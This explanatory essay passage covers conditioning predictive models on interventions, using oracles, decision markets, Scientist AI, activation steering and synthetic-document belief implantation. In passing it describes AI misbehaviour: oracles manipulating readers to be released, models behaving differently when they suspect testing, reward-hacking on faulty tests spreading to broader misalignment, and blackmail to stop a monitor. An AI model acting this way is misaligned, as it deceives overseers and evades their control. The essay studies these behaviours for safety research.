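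The user could ask the predictor what it thinks caused the event before asking the main question. Hubinger and colleagues expect that users will be able to find out how likely the predictor considers various future events, but that this will be much harder for events in an imagined version of the present. Even a complete list of causes would have to leave out consequences of the event. For example, adding that riders protested against the budget cuts would make the predictor consider the crisis likely again.

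### Naming an outside cause

The prompt can supply a cause unrelated to the usual ones instead of ruling those out one by one. For example, it could say that the manufacturer recalled the town's buses because of faulty brakes. If recalls are equally common in both kinds of town and always close the line, the recall gives no information about the budget. The answer is then 0.28, and the prompt doesn't need to mention finances or any other confounder.

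Three things can go wrong, and the same example shows how much each matters.

The outside cause may not be fully independent. If towns in crisis run older buses and are twice as likely to face a recall, the chance of a crisis given a recall rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the answer also becomes 0.33. That is still much closer to 0.28 than to 0.47, so an imperfect outside cause can be worth using.

The recall may close the line only in combination with the usual causes. Suppose 90% of towns in crisis lose their service after a recall because they can't afford replacement buses, compared with 30% of other towns. The recall alone is then no evidence about a town's finances, but a closure caused by the recall is. Given a prompt that reports both the recall and the closure, the probability of a crisis is 43%, and the answer is 0.37.

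Whatever stops the buses may also affect the outcome in other ways. A landslide has nothing to do with a town's budget, but if it blocks the main road, shoppers can't arrive by car either. The prediction would include the landslide's other effects as well as the effect of losing the buses.

The same reasoning applies to the disasters that Hubinger and colleagues suggest for slowing AI development. A solar flare has no human causes, so the predictor would not infer a war or a political quarrel from it. But a flare strong enough to stop AI development would probably damage power supplies and communications, which safety researchers also need. A jump in the price of computing does less direct damage, but it could easily result from something the user didn't intend, such as a conflict or a surge in demand from a successful AI company. It is hard to find an event large enough to stop an industry,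 independent of politics and economics, and harmless to everything else.

### Letting a draw decide

A random draw is the clearest example of an outside cause. Suppose a transport ministry draws lots to decide which towns lose their bus service for a year, so that it can measure what the service is worth. A prompt stating that this town lost its buses in the draw gives 0.28, because the draw doesn't depend on the town's finances and affects shops only through the buses.

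#### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build this device into an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They want the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, because its answers can change what they describe. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may come true because it attracts investors. A very capable oracle might also write answers that manipulate its readers into releasing it.

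They propose that a random event, which they call an erasure, should occasionally hide the answer from everyone.

1. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. (This F is not the F of the barometer.)
2. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
3. If an erasure occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

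Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest forecast. One example is −(F − o)². Only erasures count, so the oracle does best by answering with the average value of F given an erasure. Because the erasure is random, this is also the average value of F if somebody intervened to keep the answer secret.

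Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. With no published forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. With a published forecast, each company earned 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the published forecast was 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. As intended, its published forecasts stayed wrong, with actual profits 30% higher than forecast.

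The design works only for questions that an automatic system can settle without anyone reading the oracle's answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment would work, somebody still has to test the treatment when an erasure occurs. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world where they read the second one's answer. The scoring system must also be safe from manipulation.

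*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked copies of a causal graph, one for the actual world and one for a world where nobody reads the answer. The answer's effects on the actual world can't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with, so no real answers are erased. This requires a planning model that somebody can edit, but a language model has no labelled variable for whether people read its output.

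#### When the draw looks rigged

Even a random draw can be evidence of something. Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance that somebody tampered with the draw, and that tampering always produces the result the user asks about. If that result has an honest chance of one in a thousand, then

P(tampering | result) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

If the chance of getting the result honestly is one in ten, the probability is only about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but in general, as with the hidden AI, the less likely a result is by honest means, the stronger the evidence of interference.

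Tampering also reintroduces confounding. If the only people who rig the bus lottery are officials of towns in crisis looking for an excuse to save money, conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand draw raises the probability of a crisis from 20% to 27% and the answer from 0.28 to 0.31. It is therefore better to ask about draws in which the desired result is fairly likely. For the oracle, this means erasing answers more often. If one answer in ten is erased, users lose a tenth of their answers, but an erasure is much weaker evidence that somebody interfered with the machine.

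Someone must also have agreed to act on the result of the draw. A ministry might well choose bus lines by lottery, but no government would destroy its chip factories because of a coin toss. If a prompt describes a lottery that paused all AI research, the result is random but the decision to hold the lottery isn't. The predictor would infer that the government is very unusual, and its forecast would be about a world with that government.

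### Markets that make decisions

Economists have met the same problem in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 12 cents suggests a 12% chance. A conditional market refunds all bets unless a further condition holds, so its price estimates a conditional probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. For example, a company could compare the share price traders expect if the board fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson calls this futarchy when governments do it.

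In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices don't measure the effect of the decision. Suppose a company would do slightly better with a new chief executive, but traders have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates the current one. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true and that the chair might harm the company in other ways. The expected share price after a firing would be low, even though the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point earlier, with an example about the 2016 American presidential election.

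#### Two coins

A promise to follow the market doesn't solve the problem, even though it would keep private motives from affecting the decision. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads, the coin with the more expensive contract gets flipped, and buyers of the other contract get their money back.

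Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. Other traders may find out which kind of coin B is. If it always lands heads, they will push up its price and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, they will push down its price and the buyer will get a refund, so the trader loses nothing. This is called the selection problem. A contract counts only if the market selects that option, and being selected is evidence that the option is good.

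Bolton Bailey ran the experiment with real traders and revealed what coin B was a day before the market closed. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders priced coin B far above coin A before the announcement. Dynomight conceded that the final prices were right, because by then everybody knew.

But Dynomight also described a version in which the bias can last until the market closes. Each day, the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, they reveal the nature of coin B. Otherwise nothing happens. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the reveal. Suppose coin B has the higher price until then. Out of 1,000 such markets, 500 close first and the organisers flip coin B, which lands heads in 295. In the other 500, the organisers reveal an always-heads coin 295 times and the contract pays, while in the remaining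 205 the buyer gets a refund. The contract therefore pays in 590 of the 795 markets where the bet stands, so it is worth about 74 cents. This keeps coin B's price above coin A's until the reveal, and in the half of cases where the market closes first, the organisers flip the wrong coin.

#### Replies to the objection

Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only when traders set a price before new information arrives and the decision then depends on that information. The remedies are to allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows, and to announce the time of the decision just before it happens. In the second coin game, a new market could open before every possible closing time, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait.

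That seems right, and it works for the same reason that stating a town's finances in a prompt does. If traders already know everything that influences the decision, learning the decision gives them no further information. But this condition is hard to meet, because a trader who knows only part of what the others know can still learn something from the final price, and so from the decision.

A commenter on Dynomight's post defends the market's ranking of options but not its prices. In a market on cancer treatments, one option might be to cut off the patient's left leg, with a 1% chance that later scans will show this to be the best treatment. Buying that contract at a low price carries almost no risk, because the market will probably cancel it. Such buying pushes up the price only while the option looks unlikely to win. Once it looks like it might win, buyers risk losing money, and people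 who think it a bad idea will sell. This probably limits the bias in many markets, but in the second coin game the wrong option stays ahead even though buyers know it may win.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem in general. Suppose two traders agree about everything except what would have happened in cases where the market cancels the bets. Nobody observes those outcomes, so no payout can depend on them. Both traders should offer the same price, even though they disagree about how good the option is.

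#### The price of random choices

Hanson and Dynomight agree that random decisions would help. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, works out what this requires. It starts with a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the only improvement was to the forecast for A, who wasn't hired. The expert can earn more by claiming that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast.

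Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honest forecasts in every case if and only if each option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The market also has to divide each score by the probability of the option the manager chose. If the manager hires A with probability 0.05, a forecast about A is scored only when A is hired, and it then earns 20 times the usual score. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the expert expects the same reward for accuracy about either developer and has no reason to influence the choice.

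The drawback is that the manager sometimes hires the worse developer. If the two developers' chances of finishing on time differ by 10 percentage points, hiring the worse one 5% of the time lowers the average chance by half a point. Doing so one time in a thousand lowers it by only 0.01 points, but multiplies the scores for that choice by 1,000, and the manager must be able to pay them. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible loss grows without limit as the random choices become rarer. Rare choices are also the most likely to arouse suspicion of tampering, which is another reason not to make them too rare.

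*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid the waste by scoring experts on observable stand-ins for each action's results. The scores don't depend on which action the manager picks, so the manager can always take the best one. However, the forecasts can only be as useful as the stand-ins. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using markets to make real decisions as a generally hard problem.

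A company that follows a predictor's advice and then trains the predictor on the results is in much the same position as the manager. The company never finds out what would have happened under the options it rejected, so the predictor can stay wrong about them however much more it is trained, unless the company sometimes tries them.

### Telling a model that something was imposed

The simplest approach is to state in the prompt that somebody set the variable from outside, and rely on the model to account for this. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could do so in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In each prompt, they described a small causal graph in words, such as "A causes B and A causes C". They then stated that there was a "perfect intervention" on one of the variables and asked whether one variable still affected another.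 For instance, if A causes B and somebody sets B, changing A no longer changes B.

A model could score well on many of these questions just by repeating the arrows in the description, because most interventions leave most arrows in place. Kasetty and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without the intervention. The model got credit only if it described the original graph correctly and identified whether the intervention had changed the answer. Cases where an arrow disappears are the most informative, because copying the description gives the wrong answer.

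With random letters as names, GPT-4-turbo was right between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on the graph and the intervention. GPT-3.5 ranged from 36% to 87%, and LLaMA-2, an open model, from 16% to 69%.

The next test checked whether memorised facts affected the answers. Kasetty and colleagues took names from a public collection of real causes and effects that GPT models could recall, according to earlier work. In the control version, the relation in question was not in the collection. In the other version, some of the described relations contradicted facts in the collection. The table shows the share of correct answers when the intervention was on B.

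| Model | A causes B: control | A causes B: contradicts known facts | A affects C through B: control | A affects C through B: contradicts known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4-turbo's fall from 0.90 to 0.57 suggests that familiar facts could override what the prompt described, though each figure comes from only 15 sets of names and GPT-4 had trouble with a different graph. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a historical baseline and don't show what models can do in 2026. Tests of newer models should still use the same controls, which are unfamiliar names and questions where ignoring the intervention gives the wrong answer.

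Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, avoided memorised facts by training small networks on numbers. Each sequence listed pairs of values that followed the rule y = βx + u, with β fixed within the sequence and a different noise value u for each pair. The sequence then indicated one of the pairs and gave a new x, and the network had to predict what that pair's y would have been with the new x.

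Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 1, y = 2.5. The noise was 0.5, so changing x to 3 would have made y 6.5. A network that ignored the noise would predict the average, 6. To get 6.5, the network has to infer β from the other pairs and add the noise from the chosen one, which corresponds to Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual. Since β changed from one sequence to the next, the network couldn't succeed by memorising a single rule.

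A twelve-layer transformer came close to the best possible error. Three older types of network also learned the task but needed more examples. Versions without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer copy information from earlier in its input, did no better than guessing the average. Deeper networks did better than shallower ones with the same total number of attention heads, and training on more varied data also improved results. The method also worked for several curved relationships and for noise that multiplied the result instead of adding to it.

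The transformer learned this by prediction alone, but its input never stated in words that x had been changed. The new value always came in the same place, after a marker pointing to the chosen pair, and in every training sequence a value in that place was an imposed one. The marker got its meaning from the training data, like the DO labels in the previous section. The results show that a transformer can carry out the calculation, but a language model would also have to detect from ordinary wording that the calculation is needed.

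#### Knowing the answer and writing the story

A model can answer questions about an intervention correctly and still write as if the event had only been observed. Suppose a user explains that a bus line was closed by lottery and asks whether this suggests a budget crisis. The model says no, but when the user asks for the local newspaper's front page a year later, it writes about a bankrupt council, because articles about lost bus services in its training data are often about budget cuts.

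The first answer is a statement about an intervention, while the front page is a sample from the model's distribution over texts, so the two may not agree. Neither Kasetty and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues tested whether they do, since the models in one study gave a yes or no and those in the other gave a single number.

One could test this by generating 1,000 front pages and counting the towns in crisis. There should be about 200 if the model treated the lottery as an outside cause, and about 670 if it responded to the closure in the usual way. The user would have to know the right proportion in advance, so the test would work best with facts from a simulated world or a real randomised trial.

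If the model fails, the user can carry out the back-door formula by sampling.

1. Without mentioning the bus line, ask the model to describe a town, including its finances.
2. Add to the description that the lottery has closed the bus line.
3. Ask for the front page a year later.

The first step produces about 200 towns in crisis and 800 with sound finances, since the prompt doesn't yet mention the closure. If the continuations follow the table of invented probabilities, 120 of the towns in crisis and 160 of the others have a wave of shop closures. That makes 280 in 1,000, which is the interventional answer.

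The method works only if the description includes every important confounder and the model doesn't revise the description when conditioned on the closure. It also applies only to events that could happen in the situation described, so it would not help with chip factories that vanish from a peaceful world.

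## Does it help to fix facts or internal states instead of text?

The methods described so far work through text, so a user can only condition on what a document might contain. Hubinger and colleagues end their paper with a list of open problems, including whether any other kind of conditional is available. They suggest trying to fix a model's internal states instead of its inputs. Another possibility is to build a predictor that can condition on facts themselves, not only on reports of them.

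### What the predictor takes to be true

In the example of the diamond in the vault, a good predictor of the camera's images probably has to represent where the diamond is, even though it outputs only images. The report by Christiano and others is about how to get at that representation. They want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is in the vault, not whether the camera will show one there. The difference matters most for planning. Someone who always chose the plan predicted to put the most happy people on camera might get one that makes people look happy without making them happy.

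Hubinger and colleagues looked for uses of a predictor that don't need this access, which is why they settled for observation conditionals. With access, a user could condition on the fact itself. A prompt weights each hidden state of the world by how likely that state makes the text. A fact F rules out the states in which F is false and leaves the others in their original proportions:

P(s | F) = P(s) / P(F) if F holds in s, and 0 otherwise.

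In the buried treasure example, conditioning on a news story about the find gave a 0.77 chance that last week's survey had found metal. That was below 0.90 only because the story might have been a hoax, so conditioning on the treasure really having been under the road last week gives 0.90. But if somebody buries a chest tonight for the road crew to find, the chance that the survey found metal is still 0.10. Conditioning on the fact instead of the report therefore moves the answer further from the interventional one.

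### A predictor of statements

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes plans for a predictor that learns the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". LawZero, a nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the design Scientist AI.

The first step is to rewrite the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a measurement, the output of a program, or a proved statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a given source said something on a given date. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to say so too,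 while a model trained on the rewritten data should only learn more about the people who say it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the mathematics. A query consists of a condition x and a statement y, each of which can combine simpler statements with "and" and "not". The predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

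where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the rewritten dataset of n records. A user could therefore condition on "a newspaper reported that the chip factories are gone" or on "the chip factories are gone", and would get different answers.

Most of the data are communication acts, so the predictor needs a way to learn about the facts behind them. Whenever somebody in the data asserts x, a second component called the Explainer has to propose "x is true" as one possible explanation. The predictor gives this explanation a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the explanation helps account for the data. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to do well as explanations, because a single fact about a chemical compound can account for what many people say about it. An explanation that mentioned only people and their motives would have to account for each claim separately.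 They present this expectation as an assumption for others to test.

The design depends heavily on this assumption. "X is true" might come to mean something like "well-informed people would say X", which would fit most of the same data. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) acknowledges that separate syntax for facts and claims does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The later paper also allows that a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words. It specifies what rewriting the data has to achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it, so researchers have yet to build the main component of Scientist AI.

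### Facts have causes too

In the chip factory example, suppose the design works but half of the documents reporting the factories' loss are fiction with no connection to real events.

| Condition | Chance of a war | Chance that safety research continues |
|---|---|---|
| A document reports the loss | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The loss is a fact | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Somebody imposes the loss | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Conditioning on the fact removes every doubt about who wrote the document and why. Those doubts also weakened the inference from lost factories to a war, so the predicted chance of a war doubles without them. Q(y | x) is an ordinary conditional probability, so a user who got too many predictions of war from prompts about lost factories would get even more from a predictor of facts.

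Fact conditionals are more useful when the worry is deception. In the earlier example, observing that everyone acclaimed a solution to the alignment problem gave a probability of 0.91 that a hidden AI had produced it. Suppose such an AI would publish a correct solution only 1% of the time and a convincing fake otherwise. If the user conditions on the published solution being correct, the fakes drop out, and the probability of the AI is about

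0.001 × 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

Flawed papers that fool the experts are also excluded. All of this depends on the predictor distinguishing a correct solution from one that merely looks correct to every expert, and the data are least useful for making that distinction.

### The predictor's own answers

Bengio and colleagues do use the do-operator, but they define it only for the predictor's own published answers. Write Q̃(y | x) for the probability that the system releases in reply to a query. The predictor has to learn to answer questions of the form

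Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

which ask how likely y would be if the system released the answer q to some question about a and b. This protects it from self-delusion. Releasing an answer may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but must not change its beliefs about the past. "Past" here covers the training records and anything that could have caused them.

That rule alone would not be enough for other variables. Suppose a user imposes the loss of the chip factories in 2030 on a predictor whose data end in 2026. A war in 2029 would come before the loss, but the paper counts it as part of the "future", so the rule would let the predictor infer a war from the loss, which Pearl's surgery would prevent.

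A published forecast can change what it describes, so Bengio and colleagues also want the released answer to remain correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

One of Armstrong and O'Rorke's imaginary companies earns a profit of 4.2 plus 60% of any published forecast of that profit. Their oracle would publish 6, the company's profit when nobody sees a forecast. The forecast that satisfies LawZero's condition is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. LawZero's condition also answers critics' complaint about the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a predictor which ignores its own influence would be forecasting a world it isn't in.

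Some questions have several consistent answers. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. Separate, inspectable code would choose between such answers, so that the predictor has no part in the choice. During training, the predictor would only answer questions about what would happen if it gave the answer q, for many values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting accurate answers to these questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor with interventional statements generated from causal graphs, and with toy situations in which its predictions affect the outcome.

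### Can it learn causes from a fixed dataset?

Critics of Scientist AI also argue that conditional probabilities are associations, and that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, however much data it has. The barometer example supports this, since no record of readings and storms can distinguish our world from one where the needle causes storms.

Bengio and colleagues don't reply to this charge directly, but their design suggests an answer. The prior P_0 is a distribution over causal models, each of which is a program that computes every variable from its causes and some noise. The data change the weights of these models. For any variable x, one could in principle compute the effect of imposing a value on x in each model, then average the results using these weights, as prior-data fitted networks do over simulated worlds. Causal assumptions enter through a preference for short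 programs, a rule that effects can't precede their causes, and a requirement that future events follow mechanisms already at work in the past. The data also contain reports of other people's experiments and many statements about causes, and those about barometers are usually correct.

The critics are right that associations are not enough, but the design does not rely on associations alone. Their objection still applies where more than one causal model is consistent with the assumptions and the data. Bengio and colleagues accept that some models will remain indistinguishable, and give the harmless example of whether mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds or the reverse. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a Scientist AI with two theories that fit equally well would average over them rather than seek an experiment to decide between them. For a barometer that nobody had ever written about,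 its answer would therefore fall between 0.30 and 0.79, depending on the prior.

### Changing a belief inside the network

In the other approach, researchers look inside an existing network for the pattern of activity that goes with a belief and change that pattern, so they don't need a new kind of predictor.

To find the pattern, they can run the network on two sets of prompts that differ in the relevant respect and subtract the average activity for one set from the average for the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls this the standard method. The result is a direction v. Researchers then steer the network by adding a multiple of v to its activity h at some layer while it processes a new prompt:

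h̃ = h + λv.

The number λ sets the strength of the change.

Fixing an internal state is a full intervention inside the network, because nothing in the earlier layers can respond to it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the same definition, in which an intervention replaces one mechanism, and the principle that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. But fixing a belief may not give the same answers as imposing the fact. To check this with the example of the town's bus line, suppose somebody makes a network represent the line as closed without changing the prompt.

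| What the edit amounts to | Chance of a budget crisis | Chance of a wave of shop closures |
|---|---|---|
| A change in wording only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| An observation that the line has closed | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| An intervention that closes the line | 0.20 | 0.28 |

An edit acts like do if it leaves the first number where it was and moves the second to 0.28.

One reason to expect the middle row instead is that a network that performs back inference works from effects to causes. It computes that the line has closed and then, in a later layer, that the town is probably in crisis. If a researcher sets "closed" early in the network, the later layers can therefore infer a crisis from it, just as they can from an ordinary report of a closure. To prevent this, the researcher would have to find both internal states, then set "closed" while holding "crisis" at its old value.

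Editing later, after the network has estimated the town's finances, might avoid changing that estimate, but it could also come too late to affect the prediction about the shops. An edit can lose its effect from one layer to the next. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports that replacing a small network's internal record of some observations had its full effect in layers 0 to 6 and none in layer 7.

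### A board with nothing hidden

The first well-known edits of this kind involved Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, which it had to continue with a legal move. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but probes could still read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

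Those probes had to be non-linear, which made the representation look complicated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later researchers found simple directions for the discs once they labelled them "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that editing along these directions changed the predicted moves in the same way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found similar board representations in all of them.

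These edits pass half of the bus-line test, because when the researchers changed a fact that the network represented, the consequences of that fact followed. The other half can hardly be tested here. The position on an Othello board depends entirely on the moves, and the list gives every move, so nothing hidden is left for the network to revise. The same is true when a user states a town's finances in the prompt, and in that case observation and intervention give the same prediction anyway.

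*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) comes closer to changing a hidden cause. A language model read long sequences of words that followed the links of an unseen network, shaped like either a grid or a ring, and had to predict which word could come next. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to its activity on ring sequences moved its predictions 45% of the way towards those it made for a grid, while random directions did almost nothing. Copying across the full activity from grid sequences also raised the probability of grid links that the sequence had never shown, so the model was not only repeating pairs of words it had seen. But the researchers changed the cause and watched its effects, which is easier because the model already predicts the next word from the hidden shape. An intervention on a prompt's subject usually has to change an effect without disturbing its cause.

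### Steering the belief that somebody is testing

Safety researchers have a practical reason to try this on larger models. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it internally represents the situation as a likely test, so they would like to turn that representation off and see how its behavior changes.

Donnelly and colleagues compared prompting with steering the model's internal activity, using the model they had trained to print § whenever it classified an input as a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation reduced the symbol's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. A line saying that the model was in deployment reduced it much less. They point out that people can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering worked less well than the prompts. For this belief, then, conditioning on an ordinary observation worked better than intervening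 on internal states, provided the observation ruled out evaluation.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of how steering a model's test awareness changes its behaviour. In one, a model had refused a harmful request while remarking that it seemed hypothetical. Steering away from test awareness removed the remarks, but the model still refused. In another, the same kind of steering removed the remarks and the model carried out the harmful task. A third model had refused a task but complied when steered towards test awareness. That makes sense if the model concluded that nobody would be hurt in a test, since changing a belief should also change the conclusions that follow from it. The first example is harder to interpret, because the refusal may never have depended on the model suspecting a test, or the steering may have suppressed the talk of tests without changing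 the belief.

Evidence about the side effects of setting an internal state is less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. If a model is sycophantic because it believes that researchers are reading, imposing sycophancy should not change that belief. Instead the belief grew stronger, as it would in someone who observed the sycophancy and inferred that researchers were reading. Another possibility is that the two directions overlap inside the network, so that steering along one also changes the other.

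*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* offers a way to look for such leaks. For every pair of behaviours, it measures how fast one changes as researchers steer the other harder, up to the point where the text begins to break down. With a causal graph of the beliefs involved, one could check whether steering a belief changes only its effects, not its causes. Steering harder is unlikely to help because, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together, and the answers become less relevant and less fluent.

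An internal edit can itself be evidence that a model is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can be fine-tuned to detect steering and identify the concept involved, including concepts outside the training examples. Such a model could infer that only an experimenter would tamper with its activity, so steering it to believe that nobody is testing it would suggest that it is being tested. This ability took special training and did not help the models resist steering, so the problem may not yet be serious in practice. But if the model can detect an edit, the edit loses its one clear advantage over a prompt, which is that the model can't consider where the edit came from.

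### Training on invented documents

Researchers can also change a network's weights so that it holds a belief from the start, rather than changing its activity for one prompt. Some methods alter a few weights directly. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, used a model edited this way to place the Louvre in Rome. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers as if some false claim were true, and researchers then train another model on them.

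Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared the two approaches to a persuasive prompt. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For the document approach, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic texts per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They added the web pages partly because models trained without them tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

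One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that had learned the claim from a prompt or from documents mostly gave answers consistent with it. Editing the weights directly worked badly, often producing one consequence of the claim without the rest. The researchers then challenged the models, for example by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for several turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while those trained on documents mostly kept it.

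The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Counterfactual prompts fail in the same pattern, which is not surprising because synthetic documents are also text, only presented in training instead of in a prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that such a model may be playing a role, and that it is as hard to find out whether a model holds an implanted belief as any other belief.

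The bakery questions show that the method changes beliefs about a claim's consequences. They do not separately check whether beliefs about its causes stay the same, as they would under the do operator. That depends largely on what the researchers write. Slocum and colleagues start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim holds, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. The description has to settle such questions in advance.

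*EVEDIT* (2024) makes a similar point formally. It defines an edit relative to a "deduction anchor", the knowledge an editor holds fixed, and removes whatever conflicts with what follows from the anchor and the edit together. With a causal graph, a natural anchor would be everything except the effects of the changed fact. A researcher who had the graph could commission thousands of documents about towns that lost their buses while their budgets stayed the same. But the documents would need some reason for the loss, such as a lottery, and the model would then condition on that reason.

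#### Does an implanted belief block an inference?

Jose and Stastny (2026) effectively tested the upstream half in *Shallow Beliefs*. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to cheat on programming tasks, the model often starts to misbehave in unrelated situations too. The predictor account suggests that this happens because cheating is evidence of a certain kind of author, and the model goes on to write as that author would. Adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting largely prevents the misbehavior from spreading. The line works like the recall that explained why a town had lost its buses, by supplying a cause unrelated to the author's character.

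Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting a belief beforehand would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described cheating favorably, maintained this view in debate, and approved of examples of its own cheating. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests to teach it to cheat.

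The model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. On a combined score from ten measures, where higher is worse, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents or the line in the prompt. These are few runs, but the ranges do not overlap. Models trained with that line scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The documents also led the model to learn to cheat sooner and, even before the reinforcement learning, to misbehave more in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

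Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were supposed to break. In another experiment, they used documents to link cheating with specific ethical views previously unconnected to it, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. They conclude that, at the scale they tested, synthetic documents can predictably add a new association but do not easily override an old one. Imposing a condition requires overriding old associations, because an intervention has to break the link between an event and its usual causes.
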